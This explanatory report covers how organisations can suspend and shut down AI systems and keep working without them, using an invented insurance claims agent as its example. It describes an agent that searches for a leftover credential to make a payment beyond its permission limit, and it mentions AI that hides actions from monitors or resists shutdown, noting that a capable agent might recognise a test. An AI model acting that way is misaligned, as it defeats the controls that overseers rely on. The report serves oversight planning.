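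The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't always require a disaster before an order could be issued. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". An order would be allowed after unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. An order would also be allowed if a system hid an action from its monitors or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, even if nobody was hurt.

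### If nobody decides in time

Suppose an alarm goes off at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the rule allows four hours for a decision, and nobody looks at the alarm until 9 a.m. on Monday. The rule's default determines what happens to the about 540 claims that arrive between the deadline and Monday morning.

| Default | If the fault is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| The rule lapses into operation | The faulty agent decides 540 claims | No disruption |
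| The rule lapses into suspension | 540 households wait, and the agent makes no new errors | 540 households wait unnecessarily |

A suspension rule should specify what happens when someone misses a deadline. Otherwise the agent keeps running by default, and its owner can avoid suspension by ignoring the alarm. If a missed deadline triggers suspension instead, the owner has to argue for keeping the agent running.

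A few proposals have used the stricter default. Perez describes one, California's PAUSE Act, which legislators did not pass. After a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have gone silent until a human moderator reviewed the conversation, however long that took. This would prevent the chatbot from making things worse but could leave a distressed person without a reply, so the default works only if the company employs enough moderators.

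The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives includes a similar default for appeals. If a developer asks the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order and hears nothing for five days, the bill would treat the request as refused. An official could therefore keep a model off by not replying, though the developer could still go to court.

The insurer can set different defaults for different concerns. If the doubt is about refusals, the insurer can hold the 110 or so claims the agent would refuse over the weekend and let the agent pay the rest. If the agent might be making unauthorised payments, suspension is the safer default. The timer that applies the default should run on a system the agent can't reach.

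### The order of actions

When a rule offers only "on" and "off", people delay acting because switching a system off is drastic. The rule should usually have them investigate first, then narrow the system's use, then suspend it, and finally withdraw it. They should also be able to roll back to an earlier version if it is known to be free of the fault, and to skip steps when harm is spreading quickly or can't be undone.

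Narrowing an AI system's role is easier if it is already part of ordinary work. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes that organisations decide in advance when a system should leave a decision to people, for example when it is very uncertain or meets a case unlike its training data. The paper reports no trial of this idea, but an insurer that sends unusual claims to human handlers every day has already built and tested the handover process it would need in an incident.

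The rule should also set a deadline for the first action. Microsoft recommends being able to take at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. Teams then have the first 24 hours to extend the measure to related problems, and days or weeks to fix the source. Acting before the cause is known suits AI because a bad decision can result from the training, the instructions and the customer's documents together, so investigators may never find a single defect.

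### Notice and logs

If the insurer doesn't tell staff about a suspension, they may mistake it for an ordinary outage and restart the agent, or paste claims into other chatbots. Customers may keep waiting for an answer that isn't coming. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first and help them switch to a substitute, while an email or a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would also require the developer to confirm to the government that it had carried out an order, and require the government to verify this.

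A notice should say what has stopped, what people should do instead, and when they will hear more. It shouldn't explain how to exploit the fault. The developer needs early notice as well, because the same fault may affect other insurers.

Investigators also need the agent's logs, its instructions, the exact version of its model, and the payment records. If staff restart the agent or change its settings before these are saved, they may destroy the evidence the insurer needs to find the fault and show that it is gone. Perez found only one partial requirement to preserve such evidence in the laws he surveyed, a Chinese rule that a company must store the relevant records when it limits or stops a humanlike chatbot over a major security threat. He recommends keeping essential records where the agent can't alter them.

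Saving everything would create a privacy problem, since claims contain medical and financial details. Microsoft advises organisations to settle this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident. The insurer could limit access to the saved copies and delete them a year after the case closes.

### Time limits and restart conditions

A suspension without a time limit can last because nobody has the job of ending it. The expiry dates Perez proposes would prevent this, but they would also help an owner who stalls. The insurer can address both problems by basing the result of a missed review on who is at fault. The agent returns to narrowed use if the reviewers don't meet, but stays off if the owner still owes them evidence.

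Promises to customers can also push a company to restart too soon. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer whose contracts guarantee a minimum level of service may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model, and they suggest writing exceptions into the contracts. The insurer promises a decision within 48 hours, so it needs an exception for suspensions and should tell customers about it when they buy the policy.

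If the rule doesn't state restart conditions, the owner can't prepare a case for restarting the agent, and whoever is most impatient may decide when it is ready. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restarting a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside experts involved in the testing, but they don't define the bar.

A test can also be too easy to pass. Engineers usually check a repair to ordinary software by repeating whatever made it fail. Microsoft points out that one successful repeat proves little about an AI system, because its answers vary. If the agent still mishandles a certain claim one time in ten, it will pass a single repeat 90% of the time but 30 repeats in a row only about 4% of the time. Even then, the repair may work only for that claim, so the test should include new ones. Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each repair,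 with written criteria for ending it.

### Recording decisions, including decisions to carry on

The rule should require a note whenever somebody leaves the agent running after a warning. Without a note, nobody can tell later whether that person made a reasonable judgement or never read the warning. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has this gap, because it would require the Secretary to report to Congress on each order but not on incidents that led to no order.

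The insurer can also put an expiry date on each decision to keep the agent running. A manager who leaves it running after an alarm would have to decide again a week later. Continuing to rely on a doubtful system would then take some effort, as stopping it does.

### A sample rule for the insurer

The example below uses invented numbers. The agent refuses 300 claims a week, and about 2% of its refusals are normally wrong. Each week, handlers decide 50 of the refused claims again without seeing the agent's answer, which gives a sample of 200 every four weeks.

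| Trigger | Action | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 wrong refusals in a four-week sample, or two handlers report the same concern in a week | The duty manager has handlers recheck 100 more refusals | 5 working days | Handlers decide all refusals |
| 10 to 19 wrong refusals, or 7 or more in two samples running | The duty manager has handlers decide refusals of the affected type | 24 hours | Handlers decide all refusals |
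| 20 or more wrong refusals, or a day without working monitoring | The duty manager suspends the agent | 4 hours | A timer suspends it |
| Any payment outside the agent's permissions | Software revokes its payment credentials at once, and the duty manager decides whether to suspend it | 1 hour | A timer suspends it |

1. This rule covers the claims agent, all versions of its model, its credentials and its monitoring.
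2. A duty manager who doesn't report to the head of claims answers every trigger. If she doesn't respond within 15 minutes, her deputy takes over.
3. The head of claims, the safety officer or the senior handler may narrow the agent's work for any stated reason. Any of them may suspend it for up to 24 hours if narrowing wouldn't contain the suspected harm.
4. Within an hour of any action, the data team copies the logs, instructions, model version and payment records to storage that the agent can't reach.
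5. The safety officer tells staff immediately, the developer within four hours and waiting customers within one working day. She tells the regulator within two working days if the fault may have affected more than 100 customers, or sooner if the law requires it.
6. The safety officer, the internal auditor and the senior handler review a suspension within 24 hours. Two votes keep the agent off. If no two agree, it returns to narrowed use and the operations director decides within a day.
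7. The reviewers meet again every seven days. If they miss a meeting, the agent returns to narrowed use, unless its owner still owes them evidence. After 90 days the board decides whether to withdraw it.
8. To return to full use, the agent must handle each known failure correctly 30 times and make no more than 6 wrong refusals in a fresh sample of 200. After a permissions fault, it must also fail in 100 attempts to make a forbidden payment. The safety officer and the auditor must both approve.
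9. The agent then takes a quarter of the affected work for two weeks. The watch period ends after a four-week sample with fewer than 7 wrong refusals.
10. The owner reopens earlier decisions that the fault may have affected.
11. Whoever answers a trigger records what she knew, what she decided and why. A decision to leave the agent running lasts seven days.
12. Nobody may change a limit while a case is open.

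If the agent stays at its normal error rate, these limits will cause one or two unnecessary investigations a year and an unnecessary narrowing about once every four years. If the error rate rises to 6%, the limit of ten will catch it in the first full four-week sample about three times in four. In the restart test, an agent that is back to normal will fail the fresh sample about 11% of the time, and one whose refusals are still wrong 6% of the time will pass about 4% of the time.

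### First test: a slow rise in wrongly refused claims

Suppose the agent begins to misread photographs of storm damage, and the problem grows over the autumn.

| Weeks | Wrong refusals in the sample of 200 | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| 5 to 8 | 6 | Nothing |
| 9 to 12 | 8 | An investigation |
| 13 to 16 | 11 | Narrowing |

After week 12, handlers recheck another 100 refusals and find five mistakes, four of them about storm damage. The duty manager could narrow the agent's work on this evidence, but the head of claims tells her that autumn always brings more disputes, and she decides to leave the agent's work unchanged. She has to write down her reasons and decide again each week.

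When the next sample contains 11 mistakes, she no longer has a choice. Within a day, any storm claim the agent would refuse goes to a handler. That is about 100 claims a week, which the remaining 20 handlers can manage. The agent continues to approve and pay claims. Nobody has yet found the cause or shown that a refusal did a family lasting harm. The only evidence is the 11 mistakes, when the insurer would expect about four.

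The handlers then reopen the storm claims refused since week 5. Judging by the samples, the agent wrongly refused about 80 more households than usual in that time. If the developer supplies a fix, handlers can check the agent's next 200 proposed storm refusals in about two weeks, since they are already deciding those claims. If they find nine mistakes, the agent fails the check and storm refusals stay with the handlers.

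The rule was slow: it took eight weeks from the first small rise to start an investigation and four more to force an action. A larger sample would have shortened this but taken handlers away from customers. The duty manager could also have acted a month earlier, and the reviewers can use her note to ask whether she should have.

### Second test: one payment outside the agent's permissions

The agent pays a customer $6,200 for a burst pipe, although it needs a handler's approval to pay more than $5,000. The claim is valid, the amount is correct, and the customer is happy.

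A program that compares bank records with the agent's permissions notices the payment five minutes later and revokes the agent's payment credentials. The duty manager now has an hour to decide whether that is enough. The bank record shows that the payment was made with a credential that isn't on the agent's list. She can't tell whether the agent has others, so narrowing its permissions may not contain the problem, and at 2:50 she suspends the agent. If neither she nor her deputy had answered, the timer would have suspended it at 3:15.

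That evening the data team finds an old credential with a $10,000 limit that a former employee left in a shared folder. When the payment failed with the agent's usual credential, the agent searched for another one. It meant no harm in any ordinary sense, but it would probably have done the same with the next large claim, even a false one.

On Wednesday afternoon the reviewers agree that the agent can return to narrowed use, in which it decides claims but staff release the payments. By then, about 170 claims that the agent would have decided are waiting. Before the agent can make payments itself again, the data team must cancel the old credential, search for others and run the 100 forbidden payments on a copy of the system. Some of those tests should leave a spare credential where the agent can find it, to see whether it still uses one, though a capable agent might recognise the test.

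The payment harmed nobody, so a head of claims who demanded proof of serious harm would have had no reason to suspend the agent that Tuesday. The rule triggered a suspension because the payment limit had failed, and the insurer had been relying on that limit when it let the agent handle money.

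## How can an organisation stay able to work without the system?

The authority to suspend a system is of little use if suspending it stops work that people need. After the duty manager suspended the agent that Tuesday, about 170 claims were waiting by Wednesday afternoon, which the handlers could clear within days. If the investigation had taken two weeks, 2,400 households would have been waiting. The rule would still have let the reviewers keep the agent off, but the directors would have pressed them to turn it back on.

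*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the same reasoning to far more dangerous systems. Governments might have to shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI, so they need to make sure beforehand that the harm from the shutdown would be survivable.

The law rarely requires such preparation. Perez notes that American continuity rules for hospitals, banks and electricity companies cover emergencies and recovery, but don't require them to be able to provide their services without AI. He would require such institutions to maintain at least enough service during an interruption to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing.

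A minimum service is easier to plan for than a normal one. Suppose 450 of the insurer's 1,500 weekly claims are urgent, such as those from families with no heating or a hole in the roof. The insurer's 20 handlers are out of practice and can each decide only 15 claims a week, or 300 in total, so they couldn't provide even a minimum service limited to urgent claims.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

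The insurer's continuity plan may still list those handlers as its fallback. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced" does not control the risk at all. People can take over from an AI system only if the organisation still employs them and they practise the work often enough to stay able to do it.

Shelby, who writes about British financial firms, sorts AI systems by how critical their work is and by what could replace them. Some could be replaced by another model, while people or simpler software could keep a reduced service going for others. Critical systems that nothing could replace are the dangerous ones. For example, a bank might switch from rule-based payment checks to a machine-learning model and then discard the old rules. It could avoid this danger by keeping the rules up to date.

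These examples are invented, and Shelby has no data showing that firms using the method cope better. But the method draws attention to an easily missed change. A company can replace its AI customer-service assistant while it runs a fully staffed contact centre, but not after managers cut the centre to save money, even though the AI itself has not changed.

British financial regulators already require firms to set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and to show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby would add a limit on errors, because an AI system can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. The insurer might require that no urgent claim wait more than 48 hours and that handlers decide at least 97% of urgent claims correctly. It could then test whether its fallback meets both limits.

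### What drills have shown

Banks and insurers rarely publish the results of such tests, so hospitals are a better source of evidence. Hospital computer failures mostly involve patient records, not AI, but staff face a similar problem when a system they use all day stops working.

*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 20-year review of Dutch hospitals that found 39 computer failures serious enough to disrupt emergency care. All of them closed an emergency department, and 69% also stopped operations. The review left out failures that hospitals handled without disrupting emergency care, so it can't show how often a fallback worked.

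Hospitals can often keep working without electronic health records, but more slowly. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* examined a breakdown that lasted several days in a Swedish county with three emergency departments. It found that staff had substantially more work, though the effect on crowding varied. A comparison cited in *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* found that patients exposed to such downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and stayed 4% longer in hospital after surgery.

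Bae and colleagues ran a drill at their own hospital in South Korea in July 2024. Sixty staff treated seven simulated outpatients in a virtual copy of the hospital, with the usual records and ordering systems off. They used emergency programs for prescriptions and patient information, and took every patient from registration to payment in 25 to 47 minutes. The hospital passed 80% of its readiness checks, and the drill exposed problems with user permissions. The drill took about 79 hours of staff time, excluding the work of building the virtual hospital, compared with about 150 hours for the previous year's conventional drill.

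The real hospital has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, so seven simulated patients are too few to test whether it would cope with a normal morning. The study also had no control group. It is better evidence that drills are feasible for a hospital than that they prepare it for a real failure.

Repeating a drill seems to help. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes four Swiss pharmacies that each held two exercises at least four months apart. Between the first and the second, the share of expected actions that staff completed rose from 69% to 84%, and the time needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. The sample was small, and the exercises simulated a road accident and a terrorist attack, not a computer failure. But three of the four pharmacies wrote a disaster plan because of the first exercise, which suggests that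 a first drill mainly helps by revealing what is missing.

An organisation can also use its fallback for real work when demand is low. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that switched off its main system for about 90 minutes at 2 a.m., when it had 1,936 inpatients. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency program, and each took nearly 19 minutes on average to carry out, a delay that may be tolerable at night but not on a busy day.

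One department's fallback may also depend on the rest of the organisation. When computers failed for eight hours at a London hospital, the intensive care unit had a plan and switched to paper. But the hospital had no general plan, which delayed finding the cause, according to a report to the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019).

The insurer could hold its first drill on a quiet day, with the agent on standby. The handlers would quickly discover that they no longer have permission to make payments. Later drills should last longer and come without warning, and some should simulate the week after a storm. Each time, the insurer should record how long the first payment took, how many claims each handler decided and how many of those decisions were wrong.

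Some drills should also test whether people notice a fault. In a German exercise that Bae and colleagues describe, researchers manipulated the readings on intensive care monitors, and only about 60% of the nurses realised that something was wrong with the equipment.

### Keeping people in practice

A yearly drill alone isn't enough to maintain a skill. Airlines have worried for decades that pilots will lose their manual flying skills, because pilots now spend most of a flight supervising the autopilot.

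Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots still read their instruments and handled the controls well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

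*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring than Casner's study about physical skills. In it, 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets flew a landing approach by hand. Accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Long-haul crews make far fewer landings, and the paper concludes that lack of practice erodes the skill. The fleets may also differ in other ways, but the study was much larger than Casner's. Both studies support regular practice. Inside Science reports that some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the automation occasionally, and that Casner's team recommends extra practice in flight or in a simulator.

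Practice has to cover the conditions in which people will need the skill. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after faulty speed readings disconnected the autopilot and left the crew to fly manually. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

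Claims handling is mostly mental work, so the insurer should worry most about the thinking skills that Casner's pilots had trouble with. A handler who still remembers how to fill in the forms may no longer notice that a builder's estimate makes no sense. The insurer could have every handler decide five real claims a week without the agent, including some difficult ones. The hidden sample of 50 refusals that handlers already decide each week can count towards this.

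### Exit plans and second suppliers

Keeping people in practice protects the insurer when it distrusts AI in general. If it distrusts only one product, it may prefer to switch to another. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its own business or harming its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives, work out how to move its data, and test the plan.

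DORA also requires contracts for these services to include a transition period during which the old supplier continues to provide them. This helps a firm that is leaving over price or poor service, but is much less useful if the firm is leaving because the system is unsafe, since it would have to keep using a system it distrusts. A transition period would also have been little help in June 2026, when Anthropic had to cut off its models within hours. The alternative in an exit plan can be another AI product, so a firm could comply fully and still be unable to work without AI.

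A second supplier helps most when the problem affects only the first, such as a bankruptcy or an order that covers one company's models. It may not help at all if both have the same fault. Suppose each supplier's system has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the backup has a 5% chance of being faulty when the first system is faulty. But if both products run on the same underlying model, and faults in that model account for 2 of the 5 percentage points, the chance that the backup is also faulty rises to about 42%.

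Different models can also fail for the same reason. If the insurer's own records list the wrong policy limits, any model that uses them will get payments wrong. An attacker's trick may work on several models, and two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company. Even a working backup may be too busy if thousands of other firms switch to it on the same day. The insurer should therefore ask each supplier which model and cloud service it uses, and pay to reserve some capacity. It can also send the second supplier 5% of its claims every week, so that it can find problems with the backup before an emergency.

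Switching is easier if the insurer's software connects to every model through a common interface, as Shelby recommends. However, the insurer then can't use features that only one supplier offers.

An organisation can also limit how much of its work relies on any one model. Shelby gives the example of a firm that uses the same outside model for customer service, document analysis and several internal tools. No single use may be critical, but losing all of them at once would be serious. The insurer could require that the agent and the system monitoring it use different models, and that losing any one model stop no more than two departments. The insurer would lose some volume discounts and have more systems to test.

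### Approvals that expire

Any of these measures can lapse once the people who introduced them leave. An approval with an expiry date forces somebody to check that the measures are still working. The insurer's board could approve the agent for a year at a time and renew the approval only if handlers had recently passed a drill without the agent.

The value of requiring regular renewal depends on who decides and what evidence they have, as Perez points out about processors that need regular permission to run. If the head of claims renews the approval of her own AI agent, renewal will probably become a formality.

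Automatic expiry can also do harm. A missed board meeting in January could switch off the agent in the middle of storm season. The insurer could set the expiry date for a quiet month, send a warning 60 days before, and have the agent return to narrowed use if nobody renews the approval. Handlers would then decide all refusals, and most customers would still receive their money on time.

### How to stop a system safely

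Even an organisation with a good fallback can do damage by switching to it too abruptly. Process plants plan for this by installing sensors that measure conditions such as temperature and pressure. If a reading crosses a limit, a separate automatic system operates the shutdown valves in a set order. Engineers commonly design these systems so that losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. Similarly, Perez notes that under American law, a court that orders people out of a dangerous workplace can't exclude the workers needed to shut the operation down "in a safe and orderly manner".

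IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Cutting the power to a heavy saw may leave the blade spinning, whereas a controlled stop can use the motor to brake the blade before cutting the power. The table applies the three categories to the insurer's agent.

| Category | What happens to a machine | The equivalent for the agent | When it suits the insurer |
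|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Revoke every credential at once | The agent is making forbidden payments |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then the power goes off | Finish or cancel open claims, then revoke the credentials | Wrong refusals are slowly rising |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, and the power stays on | Stop giving the agent claims but leave it its access | Routine maintenance |

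The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The insurer should likewise avoid category 2 whenever it suspects the agent of misusing its access.

A controlled stop of the agent could follow these steps:

1. Send new claims to the handlers' queue.
2. Hold any payments that the agent has requested but the bank has not yet sent.
3. Let the agent finish harmless tasks, such as saving its notes, for up to ten minutes.
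4. Revoke its credentials.
5. Compare the bank's records with the claims file, and mark every open claim as paid, unpaid or unknown.
6. Warn the finance department and the builders who rely on the agent's output.
7. Have handlers start with the urgent claims.

In a category 0 stop, the insurer would revoke the credentials first and do the rest afterwards. More claims would then be "unknown", because the agent may have requested a payment without recording it. A handler who guesses wrong about one will pay the family twice or not at all. If every payment carries a unique reference number, the handler can safely resubmit it, because the bank can refuse a second payment with the same number.

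Stopping a system can endanger people more directly in other settings. If a hospital used AI to adjust a patient's drug dose, switching it off halfway through an infusion could be fatal unless the pump reverted to a safe rate and alerted a nurse. Stopping a system may also turn off its safety checks. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* notes that hospital downtime disables automated safeguards just as staff start copying information by hand, which makes it easier to mix up patients. It recommends naming the person who decides whether to go ahead, and checking the records systematically once the system is running again.

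Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The suspension of June 2026 took this defence away from them on the same evening that the public lost Fable 5. No public evidence shows that an attack succeeded as a result, but whoever suspends a protective system needs another safeguard in place from the first minute. If the insurer switches off an AI fraud check, for example, it could hold large payments until a person has reviewed them.

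### What remains after the system is off

A safe state covers unfinished work, but what the system has already done continues to affect people after it is suspended. Frimpong calls what remains "AI debris", which includes past decisions, distorted data, changed routines and unsettled questions of responsibility.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm can remain after a system is switched off. The tax authority stopped using its fraud algorithm in 2019, but by then many wrongly accused families were in debt or bankrupt, and youth-protection services had removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, according to official reports that Frimpong cites, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

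There is much less evidence about private companies. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters may have kept applying the tool's standards out of habit, but Frimpong acknowledges that this is speculation, because nobody has published an account of how Amazon hired afterwards.

Data can carry a fault into other systems. Suppose the insurer trained a fraud model on three years of the agent's decisions. If the agent wrongly treated certain storm claims as suspicious, the fraud model may have learned to do the same and would continue after the agent is switched off. Correcting the claims file wouldn't fix the fraud model. The insurer would have to retrain it on the corrected data or stop using it. Regulators have sometimes forced companies to stop using models because of the data they were trained on. In 2021 the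 US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete both the photos it should not have kept and the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos.

To make this clean-up much easier, the insurer should label every decision and record the agent produces while it is running, and keep a list of the other systems that learn from them. When it suspends the agent, it can find the affected customers and models within days. Frimpong's proposed withdrawal procedure also includes naming someone to answer for the system after it has gone. Without such a person, a customer who discovers a wrong refusal a year later may find that the team responsible no longer exists.

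### Does a fallback waste the savings?

One objection is that the insurer adopted the agent to employ fewer people, and it may save nothing if it has to keep the old handlers, the old software and a second supplier. Its rivals can skip these precautions and charge less.

Some invented figures show how large the cost might be. At 20 claims a week each, the insurer would need 75 handlers to decide 1,500 claims. It employs 20, so the agent saves it the cost of 55 more, or $3.85m a year at $70,000 each. If it hired seven more handlers, everyone could spend a quarter of the week deciding five claims by hand, and the team would have as much time for other work as before. In a suspension, 27 practised handlers could decide 540 claims a week, enough to cover the 450 urgent ones. The extra handlers, drills and some simple backup software might together cost $600,000 a year, or about a sixth of the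 savings.

If the fallback cuts the cost of a five-day suspension from $3m to $1.2m, it pays for itself as long as the agent is off for five days at least once every three years. This counts stops the insurer doesn't choose, such as those caused by a cyberattack, a supplier's bankruptcy or a government order. With the fallback, suspending the agent would also be better than doing nothing once the probability of a fault reached 12%, instead of 30%. The calculation leaves out customers, who would bear much of the harm from a long interruption.

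For some systems, it isn't worth keeping trained staff ready to take over. A company doesn't need them to replace an AI tool that summarises meetings. For work that no person could do fast enough, such as screening thousands of card payments a minute, the money is better spent on simpler backup software.

Keeping people in practice is harder when the AI does the work better than they do. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps more often with the AI tool than before they had it. If a hospital regularly turned the tool off to keep such doctors in practice, they might miss some patients' polyps. It would be better for doctors to practise on recordings, or to examine the patient unaided first and then check with the tool. Similarly, the insurer can have the agent check the handlers' practice decisions before they reach customers.

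The best reason for regulators to require a fallback for essential services is that competition discourages companies from paying for one. An insurer that maintains a fallback when its rivals don't may lose customers to a cheaper company, and customers can't tell which insurers could still pay claims with their AI switched off. If every insurer has to maintain the same minimum service, none can gain an advantage by dropping it.

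A board may still decide that a fallback costs too much. If so, it should put in writing how many days the insurer could manage without the agent, and give that number to everyone with the power to suspend it. A safety officer who believes she can keep the agent off for two weeks will make different decisions from one who knows that urgent claims will start going unanswered in the first week.
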